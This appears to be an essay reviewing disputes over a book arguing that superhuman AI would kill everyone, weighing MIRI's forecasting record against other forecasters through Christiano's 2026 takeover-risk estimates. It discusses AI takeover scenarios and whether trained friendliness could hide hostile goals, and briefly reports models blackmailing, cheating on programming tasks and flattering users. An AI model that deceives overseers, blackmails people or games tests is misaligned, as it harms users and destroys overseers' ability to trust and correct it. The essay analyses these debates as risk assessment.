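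Yudkowsky and Soares argue that gradual progress won't save anyone, because engineers can correct their mistakes only until an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone. After that, whatever they have learned has to work the first time. Adler, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this to landing a spacecraft on Mars, where engineers can only approximate the real conditions in testing. The Mars Polar Lander seems to have crashed because they failed to anticipate something. Harms prefers the example of an asteroid that astronomers spot so late that people get only one attempt to deflect it, even though everything they know about spacecraft would be relevant.

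Barnett and colleagues reject the sharp line between before and after. Their example is Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't conquer the world either. They expect AIs to spend a long time in a similar position, while people can still see problems and fix them. They point out that from GPT-1 to GPT-5, OpenAI made its models much more obedient by releasing them, noticing what went wrong and patching it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer the general objection in the supplement with a comparison to dragons. If people tried to enslave young dragons, they argue, it wouldn't matter much how fast the dragons grew, because the adults would roast the people anyway. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows this about them.

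Harms is right that slow progress doesn't provide a second try at the dangerous step, but practice can make the only try much more likely to succeed. How much it helps depends on how many of the problems appear early. Take some invented figures. Without practice, developers would fail 90 percent of the time, and each weaker generation they work with halves that. A share $s$ of the risk is different, because it comes from problems that appear only once an AI could win. If practice does nothing for that share and such problems are always fatal, then after $k$ generations

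$$P(\text{failure})=s+(1-s)\times0.9\times0.5^{k}.$$

With five generations and no hidden problems, the chance of failure is about 3 percent. If $s$ is 0.3, the chance is about 32 percent, and more generations barely lower it.

Harms gives a reason to think $s$ is more than zero. An AI too weak to take over gains nothing from planning a takeover, so the first AI able to succeed may also be the first to try seriously. He says it is hard to predict whether this will happen. His argument is a good reason for alarm but not for near-certainty, and he says that he and some others at MIRI are more optimistic than Yudkowsky.

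Collier doesn't think there is a fixed level of intelligence at which an AI can take over the world, because that also depends on how people and other AIs respond. The biologists she had spoken to doubted that an AI could design the weapons in MIRI's stories without many slow experiments. She expects a wide range of ability between being better than human experts and being able to defeat everyone, and thinks people could still act while AIs are in that range.

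### Whether anything could count against the theory

The most serious criticism of the book is that no evidence could refute it. According to Barnett and colleagues, Yudkowsky and Soares did not anticipate language models or predict that AIs this capable would be so easy to make friendly, yet claimed when both happened that their theory had been compatible with them all along. Barnett and colleagues compare the theory to theology because it deals with "nonexistent, idealized, ultrapowerful beings" and explains events only after they happen.

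The supplement does offer some evidence, listing six kinds of trouble with recent models, including Claude's blackmail, cheating on programming tasks, MechaHitler, and chatbots that flatter users or feed their delusions. The authors say these cases look just as one would expect if AIs had alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that every item is human behaviour, even MechaHitler, since Hitler was a real person. Collier had said something similar about Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage. She thought it resembled a jealous ex-girlfriend more than an alien. Harms asked how she could know that Sydney's motive was jealousy.

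S.K. had better examples of strange behaviour, such as GPT-4o writing obsessively about spirals and asking users to post about them on Reddit, which nobody has explained. But S.K. also argued that human drives would be little comfort, since preventing an AI from going bad might then be as hard as preventing a country from turning to Nazism. If human and inhuman misbehaviour both confirm that AI is dangerous, then calling its drives "alien" adds nothing to the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares's theory would be more testable if they said what a powerful model with human-like drives would do that one with alien drives wouldn't.

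They also argue that friendly behaviour is weak evidence of a model's goals. Developers train a model until it says that it is friendly, so it would say so whatever its goals were. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could doubt anybody this way. In their example, a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be generous, might be planning to poison everyone, or might have many other motives.

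If a friendly AI and a hostile one would both behave well for now, good behaviour has a likelihood ratio of 1, so under Bayes' rule it doesn't change the estimated probability that an AI is hostile. With the colleague, that estimate starts very low, because people know a great deal about other people and hardly any of them are poisoners. With AI, the two sides disagree about the starting estimate. So the cookies don't refute Yudkowsky and Soares, but they show that their argument depends on a starting estimate that current models can't change. To support a high estimate, Yudkowsky and Soares say that most goals that would lead an AI to act nicely end badly once it becomes powerful. They would need to show that training is likely to produce those goals, not just that there are many of them.

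A ratio of exactly 1 is too generous to them in any case. Companies have put models into millions of situations that their training didn't cover, and an AI with badly wrong goals would sometimes reveal them, especially if it were fairly weak. S.K. replied that no existing model could survive without people, so none would gain by attacking them. That explains why no model has tried to take over, but we should still see clumsier signs of hostility.

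The MIRI writers have made some clear predictions, contrary to what Barnett and colleagues say. Soares said which kinds of programming he doubted language models would do, and Yudkowsky put a probability on the olympiad. These forecasts were testable, since some failed and one did well. But neither man had tied them to the probability of extinction, so no result would have been a reason to revise that probability. Christiano had made essentially the same complaint in 2022.

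The complaint is also hard to reconcile with Collier's, because language models can't be evidence against the book's argument if the argument fits anything that happens. Both criticisms can be right only if they apply to different parts of the argument. Yudkowsky's old views about how people would build AI led to predictions that failed, but his view of what a superintelligence would do has led to hardly any that people can check before one exists.

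### Reviewers who judged the argument without the record

Other reviewers mostly left MIRI's past aside. In *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's reviewer said that the only question that matters about a claim like the book's is whether it is correct. Transformer's reviewer thought the book should be a wake-up call but found it a chore to read. Mowshowitz endorsed the title with "(probably)" inserted before "dies."

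Alexander thinks the basic case is simple and doesn't depend on most of MIRI's distinctive ideas. It is that developers can't yet give an AI specific goals, AI is getting smarter quickly, and smarter creatures tend to displace others. Even after allowing for doubts about each step, he finds it hard to get below a 5 to 10 percent chance of the full nightmare within a decade. He thinks the book might have been more convincing if it had explained why people, who reasonably ignore most warnings of catastrophe, should make an exception for AI. He mentions that governments sterilized millions of people to prevent an overpopulation disaster that never came, and that experts offered reassurance about Covid until it was too late.

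Jakub Kraus, writing in Lawfare, considered the thesis unproven. He named three open questions that Yudkowsky and Soares don't settle and perhaps can't: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* was harsher. Its reviewer wanted extraordinary evidence for an extraordinary claim, but found thought experiments and unexamined premises.

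These reviewers can ignore the record because they are judging reasons, and the quality of a reason doesn't depend on who gives it. Alexander's simple case doesn't depend on who was right about neural networks in 2008. The record matters more for the step from his 5 or 10 percent to MIRI's 95 or more. Alexander has argued with the authors about why they expect such a sudden change and says he still doesn't understand it. A reader in that position can only reject their extra confidence or take it on trust, and anyone asked to trust a forecaster has good reason to check the old forecasts.

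### After a year

The argument about the book continued in January 2026, when a member of the EA Forum reposted Barnett and colleagues' essay there with encouragement from Yarrow, the critic from the fundraiser thread.

The authors left open whether language models can automate science, and for mathematics the answer is now largely yes. Parallel scaling looks less contrived than it did to Alexander, because developers now routinely get better answers by running many copies of a model together. But the gains have come over many months and several models rather than in a single night.

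That supports Collier's expectation of continuous progress, but Harms had warned her that continuous progress can still be fast. METR's time horizon has to double about 4.3 times ($\log_2 20$) to go from a working day of 8 hours to a working month of 160. If each doubling still takes about 3.6 months, developers who notice a problem in a model that can do a day's work have about sixteen months to fix it before models can do a month's work.

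## How other forecasters did over the same years

Collier and other reviewers faulted MIRI's writers for not foreseeing language models. That failure is more serious if other people did foresee them. Many people outside MIRI made numerical forecasts in contests and surveys, so their errors are easier to measure than Yudkowsky's.

### Contests and surveys around the time of ChatGPT

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, had skilled forecasters on the site Hypermind predict how AI would do on two hard tests a year later. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects, and MATH has problems from contests for strong high-school students. At the time, the best models scored 44 percent on MMLU and about 7 percent on MATH. The forecasters expected 57 percent on MMLU and 13 percent on MATH by June 2022, but the actual scores were 68 and 50 percent. The grantmaker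 Ajeya Cotra recounted these results in Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us* (2023).

The forecasters had thought it extremely unlikely that any model would pass 20 percent on MATH by then. Steinhardt had expected even less, and when they predicted 52 percent for 2025, he wasn't sure his own range would have reached that high. MATH's creators had written in January 2021, eight months after GPT-3, that bigger models were improving on it very slowly and that progress would probably stay slow without better algorithms. These specialists, who had fresh data, held a view close to Yudkowsky's on stacking more layers.

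Timing made the forecasters look worse, though. The 50 percent came from a single paper on a model called Minerva, published one day before the deadline. The best published score until then was about 7 percent, so if the contest had closed two days earlier, the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. Steinhardt wrote in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that the first year's results had persuaded him to register his own forecasts, and the scores of mid-2023 fell near the middle of his ranges.

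Surveys of researchers show a similar pattern. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning experts in 2016 when AI would reach various milestones. Their forecasts were fairly well calibrated overall, but they expected too much progress in games and robotics and too little in language. For example, they thought AI would write simple sorting programs in about 2026, but it did so in 2021. When she asked again in mid-2022, experts expected it to be years before AI could write a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT came out a few months later.

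The largest comparison comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants included experts in AI and other fields, and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Afterwards the institute looked up how much probability each group had given to the scores that models actually reached on MATH, MMLU and a reading test called QuALITY. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives 21.4, 25 and 43.5 percent for the experts and 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 percent for the superforecasters. If the three results were independent, they would favour the experts by

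$$\frac{21.4}{9.3}\times\frac{25}{7.2}\times\frac{43.5}{20.1}\approx17.$$

The true factor is smaller, because the same advance in language models raised all three scores. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well on the 38 questions settled by mid-2025, which covered subjects from climate to nuclear war. Somebody who chose advisers on AI by their general forecasting record would therefore have picked the group that was worse at forecasting AI.

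Both groups also expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only $100 million to $180 million. Cotra found this baffling and thought a run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025. Many forecasters in 2022 were evidently still underestimating how much computing power companies would buy, as Yudkowsky had in 2008.

### People who came closer

Some distinguished researchers had been much further off. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had thought that anything even remotely like a human mind was hundreds of years away. Melanie Mitchell, who studies analogy, had estimated that AI had come 5 percent of the way to human-level analogical reasoning in 20 years. At that rate, reaching it would take 400 years in total. Christiano gave OpenAI's public model ten puzzles of the kind she had worked with and reported in the comments on Jotto999's 2022 post that it got nine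 right.

Aaronson belongs with them, since he told Yudkowsky in 2009 that AI might take thousands of years. He thought he was being as uncertain as anyone could be. In 2023, he decided that he had demanded evidence from people who predicted dramatic change but not from people who predicted that things would stay the same. He also recalled thinking in 2014 that somebody could build a far better chatbot by training it on all the text on the internet, but he assumed that the experts had a good reason for not trying. His idea was closer to the method that worked than anything in MIRI's writing of the time, but he didn't act on it and deserves no more credit for it than Yudkowsky does for his unpublished ideas.

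Aaronson asked his readers whether they had foreseen the boom. Misha Belkin, a machine learning theorist, answered that in 2010 the theory had seemed to rule out such progress with any existing method. Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, wrote about the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who bases his forecasts on computing trends. Norvig found Kurzweil's reasoning thin but had to admit that Kurzweil's predictions had turned out better than his own.

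Hans Moravec reasoned much like Kurzweil. In the discussion of Jotto999's post, Daniel Kokotajlo agreed with Christiano that people who had used the brain's computing power to estimate when AI would arrive "did remarkably well", and much better than Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had called the comparison with the brain nearly worthless. It gave better dates than his theory of intelligence did, though he may be right that it has no sound basis.

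Gwern is often cited as someone who understood GPT-3 early, and he did, but only after it had surprised him. He wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that several large models from other companies had made him think the gains from size were already fading, and that by 100 billion parameters it might be hard to justify going further. GPT-3 had 175 billion, and the gains showed no sign of fading. He concluded within months that models with trillions of parameters would be both feasible and useful. But he didn't foresee the arms race that followed. He thought it unlikely that GPT-3 would change many organizations' research, "much less kick off an 'arms race'".

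The people who had predicted GPT-3's performance worked under Amodei at OpenAI. They had found that a model's training penalty $L$ falls with its number of parameters $N$ according to a power law:

$$L(N)=a\,N^{-b},\qquad \frac{L(10N)}{L(N)}=10^{-b}.$$

Each tenfold increase in model size lowers the penalty for poor predictions by the same percentage, provided data and computing power keep up. GPT-3's penalty was close to the value extrapolated from smaller models. That extrapolation was a numerical forecast, and no one at MIRI made anything like it. It covered only the penalty, not which abilities would come with a lower one.

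That step requires an argument that predicting text well takes intelligence, and this argument was also old. In 2006 the AI theorist Marcus Hutter offered prize money for compressing a sample of Wikipedia. A program can compress text only as well as it can predict it, and Hutter thought that doing this extremely well would require understanding. Like most people, Yudkowsky did not treat the idea as a plan for building AI.

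### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, checked 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) and found that most people had still underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and not by much. By contrast, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median answers to a survey about 2025 were mostly close to the actual results. The table combines results from both.

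| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40%, survey median | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks), end of 2025 | 60%, survey median | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32%, Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests), end of 2026 | 23%, Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours, most forecasters | 3 hours by April 2026 |
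| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion, superforecasters | $100 billion by July, on Todd's count |
| AI solves a mathematics problem of Millennium Prize difficulty | about 2054, median of over 1,000 AI researchers | apparently September 2026, though formal validation could take several years |

Oddly, the survey's median FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 was higher than Todd's forecast for a year later, although Todd was more bullish than most of his panel. Forecasters would seem to have understood AI well by then if scored only on the first row, and to have learned nothing if scored only on the third.

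Todd blames his own misses partly on treating test scores as if they rose by equal steps. Suppose a score goes from 2 percent to 4 in a year. Adding 2 points a year gives 10 percent after four years, while doubling every year gives

$$2\%\times2^4=32\%.$$

Doubling has to stop before 100 percent, but early on it was the better guide. He had also been unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He gave AI only a 7 percent chance of solving such a research mathematics problem by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who expected it. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

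Some bold forecasts predicted faster progress than actually occurred. In 2025, Kokotajlo and several colleagues published a scenario called *AI 2027*, which included many dated numbers so that people could grade it. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded it themselves in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They raised that figure to about 75 percent in July. But the scenario's revenue figure was too low. Its fictional leading company earned $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

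Compared with these people, Yudkowsky looks ordinary in having been surprised by GPT-4, and he expected faster progress on the olympiad than Christiano did. But he was also asking people to accept that extinction is nearly certain, which the superforecasters who misjudged a test score were not. If he forecast about as well as other thoughtful people, that is a reason to give his estimate of the risk about as much weight as theirs.

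### Garfinkel on deferring to Yudkowsky

By June 2022, Yudkowsky had frightened many readers with a recent essay saying that the best people could hope for was to "die with dignity". That month, Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, wrote in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that they should not defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who was smart and had thought about AI risk for a long time. Garfinkel's own estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century was a low to middle single-digit percentage.

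Garfinkel offered six examples, which he called cherry-picked. He considered two of them clear failures. These were the early forecast of extinction by nanotechnology and Yudkowsky's belief in 2001 that his own small team would build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. The institute had begun designing a programming language, Flare, for the purpose. Garfinkel regarded the next three as overconfident but open to dispute. They were Yudkowsky's position in the debate with Hanson, his treatment of the early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive, and his use of "coherence arguments". These start from theorems showing that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as though maximizing some measure of value. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, had objected that almost any behaviour maximizes something, so the theorems give little reason to expect a dangerous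 AI. The sixth was that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken the other five into account.

Gwern replied that Garfinkel had missed how well Yudkowsky's broad picture held up. In Gwern's summary, Yudkowsky had expected simple, general designs that take a few dozen lines of code, solve problems in many fields at once, run on vastly more computing power and become steadily more like agents. The summary is partly fair, particularly about generality, but Yudkowsky had argued against two of these points. In the debate with Hanson, he expected AI to need little hardware, and by his own later account he had argued for a complex architecture.

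Gwern was more persuasive about the 1990s. He remembered that even on the mailing lists where people worried most about AI, many were sure that any sufficiently advanced machine would automatically be kind. Yudkowsky did more than anyone to change that, though he had needed persuading first. Another commenter pointed to a message from December 1998, when Yudkowsky had been arguing that a superintelligence should choose its own morality. In it, the philosopher Nick Bostrom explained to him that an AI could be highly intelligent without being moral.

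Garfinkel didn't think that forecasters were well calibrated just because other people moved toward their view. He imagined someone who, in 2020, gave a 50 percent chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. When Russia invaded Ukraine, most people's estimates rose but stayed much closer to zero than to 50 percent. The forecaster had been right to worry more than others did, but the 50 percent estimate was probably still far too high.

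He later said that he had not really defended his claim about how much weight Yudkowsky's views deserved, that he should have explained how he chose his examples, and that he might now drop the one about coherence arguments. He still thought Yudkowsky was biased towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

Richard Ngo granted the overconfidence and drew nearly the opposite lesson. A mixed record, he wrote, is "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, and most people without one have never made a big claim. He suggested correcting for the overconfidence and then giving the corrected view substantial weight. Suppose the value of some project depends on whether Yudkowsky's key claims are true, and that he gives them 90 percent and Ngo 10. If one halves Yudkowsky's figure, gives it 30 percent of the weight and gives Ngo's the rest, the result is

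$$0.3\times\frac{0.9}{2}+0.7\times0.1\approx0.2.$$

That is twice what Ngo's view alone would give, which he thought would seldom change a decision about funding.

Shah answered that the differences were often far greater than twofold. Preventing a future pandemic saves the long-term future only if AI doesn't destroy it anyway. By Shah's guess Yudkowsky put the chance of AI doom at 99.99 percent, while Shah put it below 50, so work on pandemics would be worth

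$$\frac{1-0.5}{1-0.9999}=5{,}000$$

times as much to somebody at 50 percent as to somebody who agreed with Yudkowsky. The arithmetic is right, but nearly all of that factor comes from the last few nines, the part of Yudkowsky's view that Ngo had already agreed to discard. Halve 99.99 percent and the factor all but disappears. Neither man was therefore defending the near-certainty that had alarmed Garfinkel's readers.

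### Records that don't exist

Garfinkel's post appeared a month after Jotto999 argued that Yudkowsky had no forecasting record. In Jotto999's view, people earn a reputation as forecasters only if they write their forecasts down in advance, word them so that everyone will agree on the outcome, attach probabilities, and make enough of them to rule out luck. A pundit who always says a recession may be coming, and reminds everyone after each fall in the market, meets none of these conditions.

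Yudkowsky provoked the post by mocking Metaculus, a site that combines its users' forecasts. In April 2022 its users had brought forward their date for an early form of general AI by about five years, and he wrote that he had spent his life watching others update in "excruciatingly predictable directions". A month later, after DeepMind released Gato, a single network that could chat, play video games and control a robot arm, they brought the date forward by about another five years. Yudkowsky replied to Jotto999 that his first remark had implied a further move within three years, and he claimed the remark as a successful prediction.

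Eli Tyre, a LessWrong member, answered that if the date hadn't moved, everyone would have forgotten the remark, or Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question. Another commenter showed how little the prediction ruled out by giving an 80 percent chance that Metaculus's date for general AI would move at least five years earlier at some point in the next three years, and saying it would probably also move five years later. Both happened, as the median moved from June 2036 in July 2022 to July 2043 in September, and then to March 2038.

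Kokotajlo thought the first version of the post was unfair because Yudkowsky had never literally claimed a great forecasting record, and Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied". Kokotajlo also thought Yudkowsky was right that Metaculus users should have changed their forecasts earlier, since Gato only combined methods that were already published. Yet he advised outsiders to trust Metaculus over either Yudkowsky or himself. A commenter found two losses and no wins for Yudkowsky in a public registry of bets, although that was before the olympiad.

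One critic noticed that Jotto999 had shared Garfinkel's post approvingly, even though its six examples fail Jotto999's own tests. Jotto999 answered that if somebody without a score suggests they have been doing well, it is reasonable to point out things they seem to have got wrong. That is fair, but a list of mistakes is weaker evidence than it looks. Two writers might each have made 40 claims that people can now check, with the first tending to be right three times in four and the second half the time. A critic looking for six mistakes would have about a 96 percent chance of finding them in the first writer's claims and more than a 99.99 percent chance in the second's. Finding six therefore raises the odds that a writer is the less accurate one by a factor of only about 1.05.

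Garfinkel had a partial answer to this. He originally chose his examples because he thought they were the beliefs that guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career. If he was right, selective choice of examples would explain much less, because a person has only a few guiding beliefs to choose from. But he realized he couldn't show this and dropped the claim before publishing.

Hindsight distorts these lists in both directions. An old joke about neural networks looks foolish now that they have succeeded. Ngo pointed out that it is also hard to appreciate how difficult the early arguments were to invent, now that many scientists fear AI. Vague wording allows either distortion. A later reviewer of Jotto999's post agreed with its standard but thought the post focused too much on one man, because hardly anyone writing about AI could meet that standard.

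### What Christiano said in November 2026

Christiano made some of the better forecasts in these disputes, notably on the size of AI projects and on automated programming. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, reported that Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, saying that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

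Two months later he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, a public series hosted by the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. He opened by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, according to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and run things as humans do today, and that a person trying to stop them would have as much success as one person trying to stop the US military. Hinton told the same audience that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control, according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026).

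In an interview the following week, published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano put the risk of AI takeover over the next year nearer to 10 percent than to 1, and significantly above 10 if companies went ahead at full speed. Without a slowdown, he saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. In 2022 he had given transformative AI a 25 percent chance by 2040. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) reports that he put the three-year risk of takeover at nearly 50 percent if the companies take no proactive steps. He wants them to stop developing better algorithms until they can protect their models and secrets from theft. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying "they should stop that right now".

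He had not adopted Yudkowsky's near-certainty. He still hopes that AIs will help to solve alignment as they become more capable, though he gives no single current approach better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence. His forecast will be hard to score. If no takeover happens by November 2027, a sceptic who had put the risk at 0.1 percent, rather than his 10 percent, will have given that outcome only $0.999/0.9$, or 1.11, times the probability he did.

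Garfinkel advised his readers to give other researchers' views as much weight as Yudkowsky's. A reader who took that advice in 2022 might have turned to Christiano, because his record looked better. Christiano now says that AI might take over within a year.
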